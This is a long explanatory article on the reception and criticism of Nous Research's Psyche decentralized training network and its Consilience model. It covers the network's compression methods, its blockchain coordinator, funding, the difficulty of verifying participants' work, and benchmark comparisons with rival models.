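# Reception and criticism of Nous Research's Psyche Network and Consilience model

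## What Psyche and Consilience are, and what Nous Research claimed for them

Psyche is a network for training large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on computers in different places that communicate over the ordinary internet. Nous Research, an AI company that releases its models for anyone to use, announced it in January 2025 and launched a trial version that May. The first large model on the network was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), but the last version it made public had been trained on about 1.2 trillion. Supporters of open-source software and of cryptocurrency welcomed the project as a way to build powerful AI outside a few rich companies, while sceptics questioned its blockchain, its model and whether it could ever match those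 companies.

Nous began in 2022 as an informal group of open-source researchers and developers, according to Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto finance company. It became known for Hermes, a series of assistants built by further training other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Fortune (2025) noted that most ventures combining AI and blockchains came from the crypto world, whereas Nous was founded by AI researchers who later adopted the blockchain as a tool. Consilience was a more ambitious project because it would give Nous its own foundation model.

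### Why training normally happens in one data center

A language model's parameters start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The training software measures the error, called the loss, and computes gradients, which give the direction and amount to change each parameter to reduce the error. An optimizer, the rule for applying the gradients, then updates the parameters, and the cycle repeats with new text. Post-training later turns the model into a useful assistant.

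Training a model on one chip would take far too long, so developers usually put a copy on each of many machines and train each copy on a different share of the text. After a single step the copies have learned different things, and unless the machines pool their gradients before continuing, they end up with many separate models. These exchanges happen several times a second, according to Transformer's AI policy article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

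The links inside a data center can carry that traffic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exchange data at up to 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Galaxy Research. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is 240,000 times slower. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), calculated how long training over such connections would take for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. If each machine sends and receives 32 bits for every parameter, one exchange takes about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take 5,000 years. For a model of Consilience's size, the same calculation gives about twelve hours per exchange, which is still far too slow for training that takes many thousands of steps.

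Engineers can reduce this load by having the machines communicate less often or send less each time. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing anything. Nous kept an exchange at every step and aimed to send less data in each one.

Decentralized training means training one model at separate sites over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from what large cloud companies do when they spread a training run across several of their own clusters. Galaxy Research uses the term more narrowly, for permissionless networks, which anyone who follows the protocol can join without approval. Consilience would not meet that narrower definition, because Nous approved the participants in advance.

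### How Psyche is meant to work

Nous Research's launch post, *Democratizing AI*, is the company's fullest description of Psyche. Each node, a participating machine or group of machines, trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data and sends the others a heavily compressed update. The compression comes from DisTrO, a family of training methods that grew out of a published algorithm called DeMo (Decoupled Momentum). Nodes also start their next step while the results of the last one are still in transit, so a slow connection need not leave expensive chips idle.

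Psyche synchronizes the nodes through a program on Solana, a public blockchain, which is a shared record that many independent computers maintain. The program, called the coordinator, holds the list of participants, tracks the stage of the run and supplies the random number that determines who trains on which data. The nodes send their updates directly to each other because the updates are far too large for a blockchain.

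Nous divides a run into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. New nodes download the current model at the start of an epoch, either from a public copy or piece by piece from other nodes, and some of the nodes save a new copy at the end. An owner of idle chips can join for a while and leave when a better-paying customer appears. Nous expected this flexibility to make computing cheaper. If a node crashes mid-epoch, the coordinator removes it and the remaining nodes train on its share of the data.

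### The model Nous announced

Nous borrowed multi-head latent attention, a component of DeepSeek V3, for Consilience. Attention lets a model weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and the latent version stores those tokens in compressed form to save memory. Consilience was a dense model, meaning that it used all of its parameters for every token, unlike DeepSeek V3, whose "mixture of experts" design uses only part of the model for each token.

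Nous Research chose 40 billion parameters as a compromise. It wanted a model small enough to train on one Nvidia DGX server and run on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, but still expected it to be capable enough to serve as a base for reasoning models and creative work. The RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits only when compressed to about four bits per parameter.

The training text was to come from three public collections. FineWeb, which contains web pages, supplied 14 trillion tokens. FineWeb-2, which covers languages other than English, supplied 4 trillion after Nous removed some of the less common languages. The Stack v2, which contains computer code, holds about 0.2 trillion tokens, and Nous planned to repeat it until it made up 1 trillion. These figures add up to 19 trillion tokens, 1 trillion fewer than advertised, and Nous did not explain the difference in its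 announcement.

Nous chose not to use more specialized datasets that, in its view, serve purely to raise scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It wanted a "true" base model, "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity". For the same reason, it planned to leave out annealing, a final training stage on selected high-quality text that makes a base model easier to use and usually improves its scores. Nous feared that annealing would limit the model's creativity. It promised to release the raw version first and an annealed version afterwards.

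### From the announcement to the end of the run

Nous Research announced Psyche in January 2025 in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, arguing that the development of superintelligence could not be left "solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs". As evidence that its methods worked, the company cited a 2024 test in which it trained a 15-billion-parameter model for more than 11,000 steps on machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs and other providers. It planned to start with a testnet, a trial version of the network, and move to a permissionless network over time.

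The testnet launched in May 2025 with Consilience as its first run. The Psyche Foundation, a non-profit, keeps the results on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its page lists an untrained starting version from April 30 and three checkpoints (saved states of the model), last updated on May 15, August 1 and August 14. Galaxy Research reported that the run went smoothly apart from a handful of sudden jumps in the loss. The team returned to the last healthy checkpoint and added a safeguard from OLMo, an open research model, that skips any update far outside the normal range.

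Nous Research then changed course, announcing in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the network would train several models in parallel. Some would be small experiments with different mixtures of training data, meant to find a recipe for later foundation models. Nous would also use the network to post-train Hermes 4 on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It described the change as "moving from provability to performance", meaning that Consilience had shown that training over the internet was possible at this size and the company now wanted good models. Nous gave no reason for stopping Consilience's training so far short of 20 trillion tokens.

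That post is undated. It mentions the initial release of Hermes 4, which Galaxy Research dates to August 2025, and it comes before the announcement of Hermes 4.3 on Nous Research's blog. The best clue to its date is a thread on Nous Research's forum titled "Psyche - Future Directions", dated October 9, 2025. If it announced the same plan, as its title suggests, the change came in early October.

Nous did not publish a final token count either. The figure of 1.2 trillion, 6% of the planned total, comes from a rival project's paper. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the project's own 72-billion-parameter model with the Consilience checkpoint that the Psyche Foundation last updated on August 14. The run may have gone somewhat further, but the foundation's page lists no later checkpoint of the 40-billion-parameter model. Training took about three months to reach 1.2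 trillion tokens. At that pace the remaining 94% would have taken roughly four more years, so Nous would have needed many more machines to finish in a useful time.

The sources disagree about whether the run had ended. Galaxy Research, writing in September 2025 or later, described training as still underway. Lidin and colleagues called the run "ongoing" as late as March 2026, although they took their checkpoint from what they called its first run. But Nous used the past tense in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, writing that Consilience "was" the largest run of its kind. The foundation's page also suggests that the run had ended, since its entries after August 14 are all models of 4 billion parameters, and most have names that match the data mixtures Nous had said it would test. Lidin and colleagues probably repeated an outdated description.

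Nous does not appear to have resumed the run. Its blog has since covered a programming model, faster pre-training methods and a $90 million funding round, but has no post about returning to Consilience. The promised annealed version is not among the foundation's models. Nous never formally cancelled the project, so "stopped and not resumed" fits the evidence better than "abandoned". Psyche continued, and Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the company's first production model post-trained entirely on the network.

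### The claims

Nous made four claims that matter for judging the project, one of them about size. At launch, when the run was still a plan, it called Consilience the largest pre-training run ever conducted over the internet. It repeated the claim after the run, for both parameters and data. The main earlier comparison is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on 1 trillion tokens across three continents in 2024. Consilience had four times as many parameters but only slightly more data, at 1.2 trillion tokens. Nous had planned to use twenty times as much data as INTELLECT-1.

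In January 2025, Nous Research also claimed that DisTrO cuts the data that nodes must exchange at every step by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That would shorten the twelve-hour exchange worked out above to between four and forty-three seconds, before counting the extra traffic when many nodes take part. The whole case for Psyche depends on a reduction of roughly this size.

Compression discards information, so a model might learn less from compressed updates. Nous Research said that Psyche could train models at a fraction of the usual cost "while maintaining training quality", and that in theory it could use chips as efficiently as a centralized cluster. A poor result from Consilience would not by itself refute the claim about the method's training quality, because the choice of data and the early stop also affect a model's quality.

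Nous also presented Psyche as infrastructure that "allows anyone to participate" in training. Its January announcement listed the RTX 4090, another gaming card, among the hardware the network would coordinate, but said Nous would screen providers during the testnet, so open participation was a later goal. Training Consilience also required more than a gaming computer. The DGX server that Nous named as sufficient contains eight data-center chips. At the price Galaxy Research gives for Nvidia's H100, more than $30,000 each, the chips alone could cost about $240,000.

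## Who welcomed Psyche, and the doubts about its blockchain and token

Supporters mainly argued that only a few companies can afford the data centers that train large models, so those companies decide how the models behave and who may use them. At Psyche's launch, Nous Research argued that this concentration of power limits who can contribute to AI and nearly guarantees systems that follow "a closed entity's vision" of how AI should behave. A shared network would let many researchers test ideas in parallel and then scale up the promising ones.

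Supporters expected idle hardware to make training affordable. Cloud companies keep buying newer chips, which leaves older ones underused. In *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, LambdaClass made the same argument about people's idle gaming PCs. LambdaClass and Nous also called the network censorship-resistant. A government can shut down a training run in one building, but it has no single operator to pressure when the network has many owners in many countries.

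Several of these supporters had a stake in the project. LambdaClass, a software company unrelated to the cloud provider Lambda Labs, was helping Nous build Psyche. The Solana Foundation, a non-profit, promotes the Solana blockchain and stands to gain whenever a prominent project chooses it. Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm whose venture arm had invested in Nous, published *Psyche on Solana*, in which Twill described AI as "the infrastructure of power" and warned that smaller organizations were largely shut out.

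### The Paradigm investment

The largest financial supporter was Paradigm, a venture capital firm that specializes in crypto. In April 2025 it supplied almost all of a $50 million funding round (Schwartz, 2025, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*). Nous had previously raised about $20 million. Paradigm partner Arjun Balaji praised Nous's "open, community-oriented approach" and contrasted it with the closed work of the leading labs.

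One anonymous source told Schwartz that the deal gave Nous a "token valuation" of $1 billion. A token is a tradable unit that a project issues on a blockchain, often to pay or reward participants. A token valuation is the price a deal implies for a project's whole supply, including tokens that do not exist yet. If all of Paradigm's $50 million went into tokens at that valuation, it would buy about 5% of the supply, but the terms are not public. The figure does not show what Nous was worth as a business, because a token, unlike a share, need not give its owner a claim on the company's profits.

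Paradigm also needed a success in AI. The crypto exchange FTX, in which it had invested, collapsed in 2022. Paradigm then signaled a move toward AI, which drew scrutiny from crypto entrepreneurs and its own backers. Nous became its largest investment in combining crypto and AI.

### Jack Clark's coverage and his test

Jack Clark writes the newsletter Import AI and co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose dominance Psyche was meant to challenge. He follows decentralized training for a different reason: it could change who controls computing power by letting groups of people pool their machines to train models that now require a single company with a lot of capital.

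Clark was cautious at first, writing in issue 384 that DisTrO, the compression method behind Psyche, might be a big deal or a "nothingburger". In issue 410 he took the $50 million round as a sign that markets were starting to value distributed AI. One round is weak evidence for that, since a single crypto investor supplied nearly all the money and Nous's Hermes models were already popular.

Clark introduced the Consilience run in *Import AI 413* with the jokey heading "Distributed training + crypto, and it's not a scam!" He described Psyche mostly by quoting Nous and did not examine the blockchain. The heading shows that he took the research seriously, but it does not settle whether the project needed a blockchain or a token.

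He was interested in what the run could demonstrate. In the same issue, he corrected an earlier report that Prime Intellect had trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 from scratch. The company had started from an existing Alibaba model, so Consilience would provide the evidence on large-scale pre-training that INTELLECT-2 had not.

Clark then proposed judging Consilience by how many separate "blobs" of computing power, or clusters, took part. He thought about four would make it an interesting demonstration that did not change the politics of computing, while about twenty would be "very meaningful". He did not explain the numbers, but his reasoning was presumably that a few large firms could supply four clusters, whereas twenty would suggest that builders could assemble a large model from many modest contributions.

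Nous did not give the number of sites in its launch post or in its announcement after the run. It named five suppliers for its 2024 test of a 15-billion-parameter model. The best clue for the testnet is in a thread on the company's forum whose title begins *Doing a new 5090 build*. Someone apparently from the Nous team wrote there that it was admitting groups with 64 H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, in eight servers of eight chips each.

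The pace of training allows a rough estimate of how many such groups Consilience used. Training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter for every token. For 40 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, that comes to about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or an average of about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second over three months. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and large training runs often achieve 20% to 40% of that maximum. On those assumptions, the run used an average of 90 to 190 H100s, or one and a half to three groups of 64.

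Twenty groups of that size would have had to run at about 3% of their maximum speed, so Consilience was probably much closer to Clark's four clusters than to his twenty, making it a demonstration by his standard. But the estimate is an average. More groups may have taken turns, or Nous may have admitted smaller ones, and only a list of participants would confirm the number.

### Who could take part

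The forum reply is also relevant to Nous's claim that Psyche "allows anyone to participate". At more than $30,000 per chip, 64 H100s cost nearly $2 million. The person who started the thread asked whether an RTX 5090, one of the most powerful gaming cards, could contribute, and was told that other hardware and smaller contributions would come "over time". Two replies welcomed the prospect, and one user asked whether there would be a whitelist of participants approved in advance.

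There was one, as Nous Research had announced in January 2025. Nous co-founder Karan Malhotra also told Schwartz that, at first, only people with access to data centers could take part.

Even without a whitelist, Consilience would not have fitted on a gaming card. Galaxy Research explained that each node keeps a complete copy of the model. Engineers commonly store each parameter in two bytes during training, so Consilience's 40 billion parameters would take up 80 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 5090 has 32.

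Besides the parameters, a node must hold in memory the gradients and the momentum, a running average of past gradients that DeMo uses to smooth its updates. At two bytes per number, each of these adds 80 gigabytes to the 80 for the parameters, for a total of 240 before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. One server with eight H100s could hold the model because it has 640 gigabytes. A gamer would need to link at least eight RTX 5090s. Nous's remark that Consilience could run on a gaming card referred to using the finished model, not to training it.

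LambdaClass's idea of training on idle gaming PCs is more plausible for smaller models. By the same calculation, training a 4-billion-parameter model, the size Psyche trained after Consilience, needs about 24 gigabytes of memory plus working space, which might just fit on an RTX 5090. Nous Research also thought gaming cards could be used for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Machines that only generate the attempts do not need to store gradients or momentum.

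Nous Research promised to make the network permissionless over time, but there is no sign that it has done so. When Nous announced the runs that followed Consilience, it described them as coordinated "with no human intermediary". This phrase describes how a run proceeds once it has started, and the company did not mention any change in who could join. Open admission was possible at this scale, since the rival Covenant-72B project trained a larger model on a permissionless network.

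### What the blockchain does

Some of the doubts about the blockchain came from Nous itself. Malhotra told Schwartz that AI researchers were broadly skeptical of crypto, largely because it leaves "a lot of room for grift". He described the founders as "crypto native" but said they had hesitated to add a blockchain until their breakthrough in distributed training. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) paraphrased this as "not in favor", which is stronger than the interview supports.

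Malhotra gave two reasons for changing course. Crypto payments would persuade people to offer idle computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction", and the blockchain would deter participants from sabotaging the model by sending back bad data. Whether these reasons are sound depends on what the blockchain does during training.

The coordinator, Psyche's program on Solana, waits until enough nodes have connected and gives them time to load the model. It then supplies a random number, which is used to assign the training text and to select the nodes that will also act as witnesses. When a node has finished its update, it announces this to the others along with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the update file and changes if anyone alters the contents. The other nodes then download the file.

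The witnesses, which train like the other nodes, then report to the coordinator which updates they have received. If enough witnesses report, the coordinator starts the next step. If too few report, or too many nodes have left, the run pauses and some nodes save a copy of the model.

Each witness reports a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. The filter starts as a row of zeros. For each update the witness receives, several formulas convert the update's identifying code into positions in the row, and the witness changes those positions to ones. Anyone can later check whether an update is in the set by looking at its positions. If any is still zero, the update is definitely missing, and if all are ones, it is probably there, though other updates may have filled the same positions. Nous accepted occasional false matches in return for a smaller and faster check.

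These checks show that an update arrived but cannot show that it came from honest training. A node could send random numbers with a valid hash, and the witnesses would correctly report that they had received the file. Galaxy Research overstated what a hash can do when it described the hash as proof that a node had done its work correctly.

### The unsolved problem of checking the work

To catch a dishonest node, another node has to repeat its training and compare the results. But even honest nodes' results will not match exactly, because identical chips can round numbers differently and small differences accumulate over billions of calculations. DisTrO adds more variation because what a node sends depends partly on its own copy of the model, and the copies differ slightly.

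Nous Research therefore proposed to measure how much honest nodes' updates normally differ and reject any update outside that range. It planned to combine three measures: how many elements two updates share, how far apart their values are in total, and how many positions differ. An attacker could fool any one of these alone, for instance by shuffling the elements of an update, which leaves the number of shared elements unchanged.

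The limit is hard to set because a strict one would reject honest nodes and a loose one would let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Repeating work also uses computers that could have trained on new text. At launch, Nous called a practical method of verification "still an open problem". Whitelisting kept the problem manageable during Consilience's training because Nous could choose participants it trusted.

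There is little record of what independent developers thought of Psyche's design. The nearest evidence is a May 2025 Hacker News discussion of INTELLECT-2, which the site frontpage reproduces. Some commenters were enthusiastic, including one who hoped that communities of experts could build models to compete with "AI monopolies". Others doubted that a decentralized network could support a sound cryptocurrency if it could not tell whether nodes were contributing productively. One objected that giving the same task to several nodes multiplies the cost. That objection applies equally to Psyche's plan to duplicate work.

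Another commenter suggested accepting any update that lowers the model's loss, because measuring the loss takes less computation than training. A critic replied that someone would still have to send the data and the model around for testing, and that improvements become very small late in training. INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning on an existing model, so not every point in the discussion applies to Consilience.

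Malhotra's security argument relied on Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working correctly when some parts fail or behave dishonestly. Solana provides this for its own records, so a few dishonest computers cannot easily change the list of participants or the witnesses' reports. But the updates travel outside the blockchain, and Solana does not check whether they were calculated correctly. SiliconANGLE reported that Nous hoped a public audit trail would help it detect and avoid data poisoning, the manipulation of a model through bad training data. A permanent record could help identify who sent a bad update, but someone would first have to notice that it was bad.

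### What an ordinary server could not do

An ordinary server could have coordinated Consilience's training, since keeping a list of nodes, drawing random numbers and counting witness reports are simple tasks. Galaxy Research noted that Psyche can also run without Solana. Nous had already used Psyche's code to train its 15-billion-parameter model in 2024, before the testnet's Solana components were in place.

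Participants who rely on an ordinary server must trust its owner, who could exclude someone, change the record of who did what, or switch the server off. A program on a public blockchain can follow rules that everyone can inspect, and it can pay strangers automatically. These advantages would matter in an open network where participants expect payment and do not trust Nous. They mattered much less for Consilience, because Nous decided who could join and its staff stepped in when the training loss jumped.

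The claim of censorship resistance has a similar limit. Solana makes the coordinator hard to shut down, but a run may also depend on a single server for its training data and on Hugging Face for copies of the model. Psyche can instead let nodes store the data themselves and download the model from each other. A run that used those options and admitted anyone would have a much stronger claim to resist censorship than Consilience did.

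### The missing token

Nous does not appear to have launched a token. In April 2025 Malhotra told Schwartz that the company had not decided whether to reward participants with its own token or with Solana's existing currency. Galaxy Research later reported that Nous had not released formal plans for one, although Psyche's documentation described a points system in which the coordinator would reward nodes for verified work.

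The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) still referred to a "yet-to-launch token" that July, though it may have been describing the situation when Paradigm invested. A token called "Nous Psyche" trades on Solana. Solflare's *Nous Psyche Price Today* lists it at $0.000001 with 239 holders and marks it as unverified. Apart from the name, nothing in the listing connects it to Nous.

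Consilience's training run offered no token, so it could not test the argument that a token would attract owners of idle computers. The points system also depends on verifying that nodes did the work, which remains an unsolved problem. If a node can earn points for fake work, payment will attract the dishonest participants that Malhotra wanted the blockchain to deter.

Someone would also have to fund the rewards. A company that sells access to its models can pay for computers out of its revenue, but Nous releases its models for free. It could charge people to train on the network, or it could rely on investors to buy the token, which would work only as long as they expected the token to be worth something. Galaxy Research listed funding and ownership among the obstacles that every decentralized training project still faced.

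Nous has since attracted investors outside crypto, but for a different product. In October 2026 it raised $90 million from Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft's venture fund M12 and others, according to Dina (2026), *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*. The money is for a business version of Hermes, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, and Dina mentioned neither Psyche nor a token. The round valued Nous at a reported $1.5 billion. The Block called that figure a "sharp step up" while the round was still being negotiated, but the earlier $1 billion was a price for tokens rather than for the company.

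## Whether the efficiency and quality claims hold up

Psyche is useful only if its training method works, no matter who coordinates the nodes. Nous claimed that the method greatly reduces how much data nodes must exchange, without slowing training or making the model worse. There is strong evidence that nodes can exchange far less data, and fairly good evidence that data centers can train this way without losing much time. The evidence on quality is mixed, and Consilience scored poorly on standard tests.

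### How DeMo and DisTrO shrink an update

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, argued that most of the gradient data that machines normally exchange is redundant. Their method sends a small part of it:

1. Each node calculates a gradient from its own text and adds it to its own momentum, the running average of its past gradients. The nodes do not average their gradients first, so each momentum develops separately. This is the "decoupling" in the method's name.
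2. The node cuts its momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform describes the 4,096 numbers as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns, each with its own strength.
3. The node picks the few strongest patterns in each block, for example 8 of the 4,096, and sends their strengths and positions to the other nodes.
4. The node subtracts what it has sent from its momentum. The remainder stays and keeps accumulating, so a weak but persistent signal eventually becomes strong enough to send.
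5. Every node adds up the patterns it has received and reverses the transform. It then moves each parameter up or down by a fixed amount, depending on whether the result for that parameter is positive or negative.

Without the subtraction, the nodes keep sending nearly the same patterns. Peng and colleagues found that leaving it out damaged training, although subtracting only a fifth of what a node had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

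Psyche can compress the updates further by having nodes send only each pattern's position and the sign of its strength (positive or negative). Nous Research reported that this made updates more than three times smaller and lost practically no useful information.

Nous compared DeMo to the JPEG image format, which uses the same transform, but DeMo does not seem to work for the same reason. JPEG works because neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so slow waves capture most of a picture. When Peng and colleagues replaced DeMo's cosine transform with random ones, training went slightly better. They kept the cosine version because it takes less compute. The benefit probably comes from spreading each transmitted number across a whole block, so that many parameters change a little instead of a few changing a lot.

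### How much data this saves

Nous's claim of a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction is consistent with simple arithmetic. A block of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes 131,072 bits. Each pattern needs 13 bits, 12 for its position within the block and one for its sign. Eight patterns therefore take 104 bits, about 1,260 times less than the full block, and a single pattern takes about 10,000 times less.

The reductions in Peng and colleagues' experiments were smaller, at 85-fold with eight patterns per block and about 700-fold with one. They compared DeMo with gradients already at 16 bits, and they used about twelve bytes per pattern.

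For Consilience, a full update of 40 billion parameters at 32 bits each is 160 gigabytes. Uploading it at 60 megabits per second would take 5.9 hours, about half of the twelve-hour exchange calculated earlier, which also included the download. The claimed compression would cut the upload to between 2 and 21 seconds.

Downloading is harder because each node needs the updates of all the others. In a run with 24 nodes and 1,000-fold compression, each node would download 3.7 gigabytes per step, which would take about eight minutes at 60 megabits per second. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this problem and wrote that they had designed DeMo mainly for "a small number of geographically distributed compute centers". That description fits Consilience's training fairly well, but not the open network of many small contributors that Nous hoped to build.

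### Whether communication slows training down

Psyche's nodes keep training while updates are in transit, so communication adds no time as long as it finishes before the calculation does. The tradeoff is that each node works with a model that is one update out of date.

Consilience's training averaged about 150,000 tokens per second over three months. If each step covered 4.2 million tokens, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, it took about 28 seconds. By a rough estimate, each of 24 nodes would need to download at about one gigabit per second to keep up with 1,000-fold compression, or about 100 megabits per second with 10,000-fold compression. A data center can easily manage either rate, but many homes could manage only the slower one.

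Nous's own tests support the claim for data centers. In the 2024 run of a 15-billion-parameter model, training sped up after Nous Research added nodes partway through. The company also reported that individual node failures did not affect the run. It later used Psyche to post-train Hermes 4.3, with 24 nodes in several data centers processing an average of 144,000 tokens per second. Nous reported that all communication between nodes overlapped with computation, making the run effectively as fast as centralized training.

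Covenant-72B provides evidence from outside Nous, although it used a different method. Under its optimizer, SparseLoCo, each node trains alone for 30 steps using AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. It then sends the 64 largest parameter changes from each block of 4,096, using two bits for each value plus the data needed to record its position. This makes each exchange 146 times smaller. Because exchanges happen only every 30 steps, the method reduces the total data sent by a factor of about 4,400, which is within the range Nous claimed for DisTrO.

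Lidin and colleagues measured 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of calculation. The nodes stopped calculating to communicate, but still spent about 94.5% of their time calculating, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. The test connection never exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads.

Covenant-72B also tried a way to check strangers' work. A validator applies a node's update and measures whether the model's loss falls on small samples of text, much as the Hacker News commenter had suggested. It penalizes nodes whose updates help less with the text they were assigned than with other text, which suggests that they copied someone else's work. About 17 nodes contributed to an average round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Participation was "permissionless" but expensive, since each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's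 B200 data-center chips.

### Quality in side-by-side tests

The fairest way to measure how compression affects model quality is to train the same model on the same data with and without it. Peng and colleagues did this with models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. DeMo roughly matched AdamW on three benchmarks. With 16 patterns per block, the larger DeMo model sent 44 times less data than the AdamW model during training. It scored 47% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, compared with 43% for AdamW.

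In that comparison, AdamW used a recommended learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) because searching for the best one would have taken too many resources. Peng and colleagues did search for it in a shorter test with the 300-million-parameter model, where AdamW performed better. They wrote that DeMo "underperforms AdamW at equal update counts", which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that it causes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence".

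An outside test also found that DeMo performed clearly worse than AdamW. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained models of 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens with eight nodes. AdamW reached a loss of 2.69, while DeMo reached 2.83 at best (lower is better). DeMo also scored about one to four percentage points lower on three benchmarks.

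In the same paper, AdamW reached a loss of 2.91 with a smaller model that needed about an eighth of the computing. Interpolating between the two AdamW results suggests that it could have matched DeMo's 2.83 with roughly a quarter of the computing DeMo used. That would be a lot of extra computing to avoid needing a fast network, although a test this small cannot show whether the difference in computing grows or shrinks in larger models.

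Sarfi is at Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, and the paper presents SparseLoCo, which reached a loss of 2.70. The two teams also disagree about DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method that communicates less often. Peng and colleagues found that DeMo beat DiLoCo at similar levels of compression, while Sarfi and colleagues found that DiLoCo reached a lower loss than DeMo but sent more data in total. Each team may have tuned its own method better. But both found that a well-tuned AdamW beats DeMo, and Nous's researchers had no reason to exaggerate that result.

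Hermes 4.3 is the largest side-by-side test. Nous post-trained the same 36-billion-parameter base model twice, once centrally with AdamW and once on Psyche with DisTrO. The Psyche version scored higher on a set of benchmarks, and Nous released both versions so others could compare them.

This is good evidence that DisTrO need not harm post-training at that size. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, because the base model had already learned most of what it knew. It also does not show that spreading the work across sites improved the model, since Nous changed the optimizer along with the network, and two runs can differ by chance.

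### Consilience's scores

Lidin and colleagues tested the last public checkpoint of Consilience in March 2026, using seven multiple-choice benchmarks and giving the models no worked examples. ARC and OpenBookQA cover school science, PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects. The table also includes LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and the score expected from random guessing. The computing estimates multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six.

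| | Consilience | INTELLECT-1 | LLaMA-2-7B | Covenant-72B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 40 billion | 10 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion | |
| Training tokens | 1.2 trillion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | |
| Estimated FLOP | 2.9 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 31.1 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 55.8 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 25 |
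| PIQA (%) | 76.1 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 35.2 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 63.7 | 70.3 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (%) | 57.0 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 50 |
| MMLU (%) | 24.2 | 32.7 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 25 |

Consilience came last on every test, although its training used about five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1's and more than three times as much as LLaMA-2-7B's. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing, but it may still have learned some of the material, because MMLU usually requires a model to pick the letter of the right answer, a skill that raw base models can lack. This explains the low ARC scores less well, because the usual scoring method for ARC compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer.

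The weak result does not show that training over the internet produces bad models. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, slightly beat the centrally trained LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, 67.1% to 65.6%, after training on about half as many tokens. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1, also trained over the internet, was about as capable as a model from Alibaba that used a similar amount of computing.

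### What could explain the scores

The testers were competitors of Nous Research. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* had already advertised an early version of the company's model as better than existing large decentralized runs "across all metrics". Lidin and colleagues also had to run Consilience on different software from the other models, because their usual program did not support its design, and an error in that setup could have lowered its scores. But the checkpoint and the testing software are both public, so Nous could easily have challenged the results. When Nous announced the end of this phase, it called the run a milestone but gave no benchmark scores of its own.

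Stopping early is a weak defense of Consilience if the only problem was too little text, since INTELLECT-1 saw less. It could matter more because of the learning rate, which controls the size of the model's updates. Developers usually start with large updates and shrink them during training, which often lowers the loss considerably. Nous's announcements do not describe Consilience's schedule. If the company had planned to shrink the updates gradually over 20 trillion tokens, they would still have been close to full size at 1.2 trillion, and the checkpoint would be worse than a model that had completed a shorter schedule.

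The missing annealing stage explains less of the gap between Consilience and Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B was already far ahead before annealing. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1% during that stage, but its scores on four of the other six tests fell slightly.

The choice of training data probably mattered a lot. Nous had avoided data meant to raise benchmark scores, and about a quarter of its planned mixture was code or text in languages other than English, while all seven tests are in English. Sarfi and colleagues used AdamW to train a 2-billion-parameter model on DCLM, a more selectively filtered collection of web pages. Training it took about 1/600 as much computing as Consilience, yet it scored slightly higher on both ARC tests, with 58.4% on ARC-Easy and 32.0% on ARC-Challenge. Consilience scored about seven points higher on HellaSwag and four points higher on PIQA.

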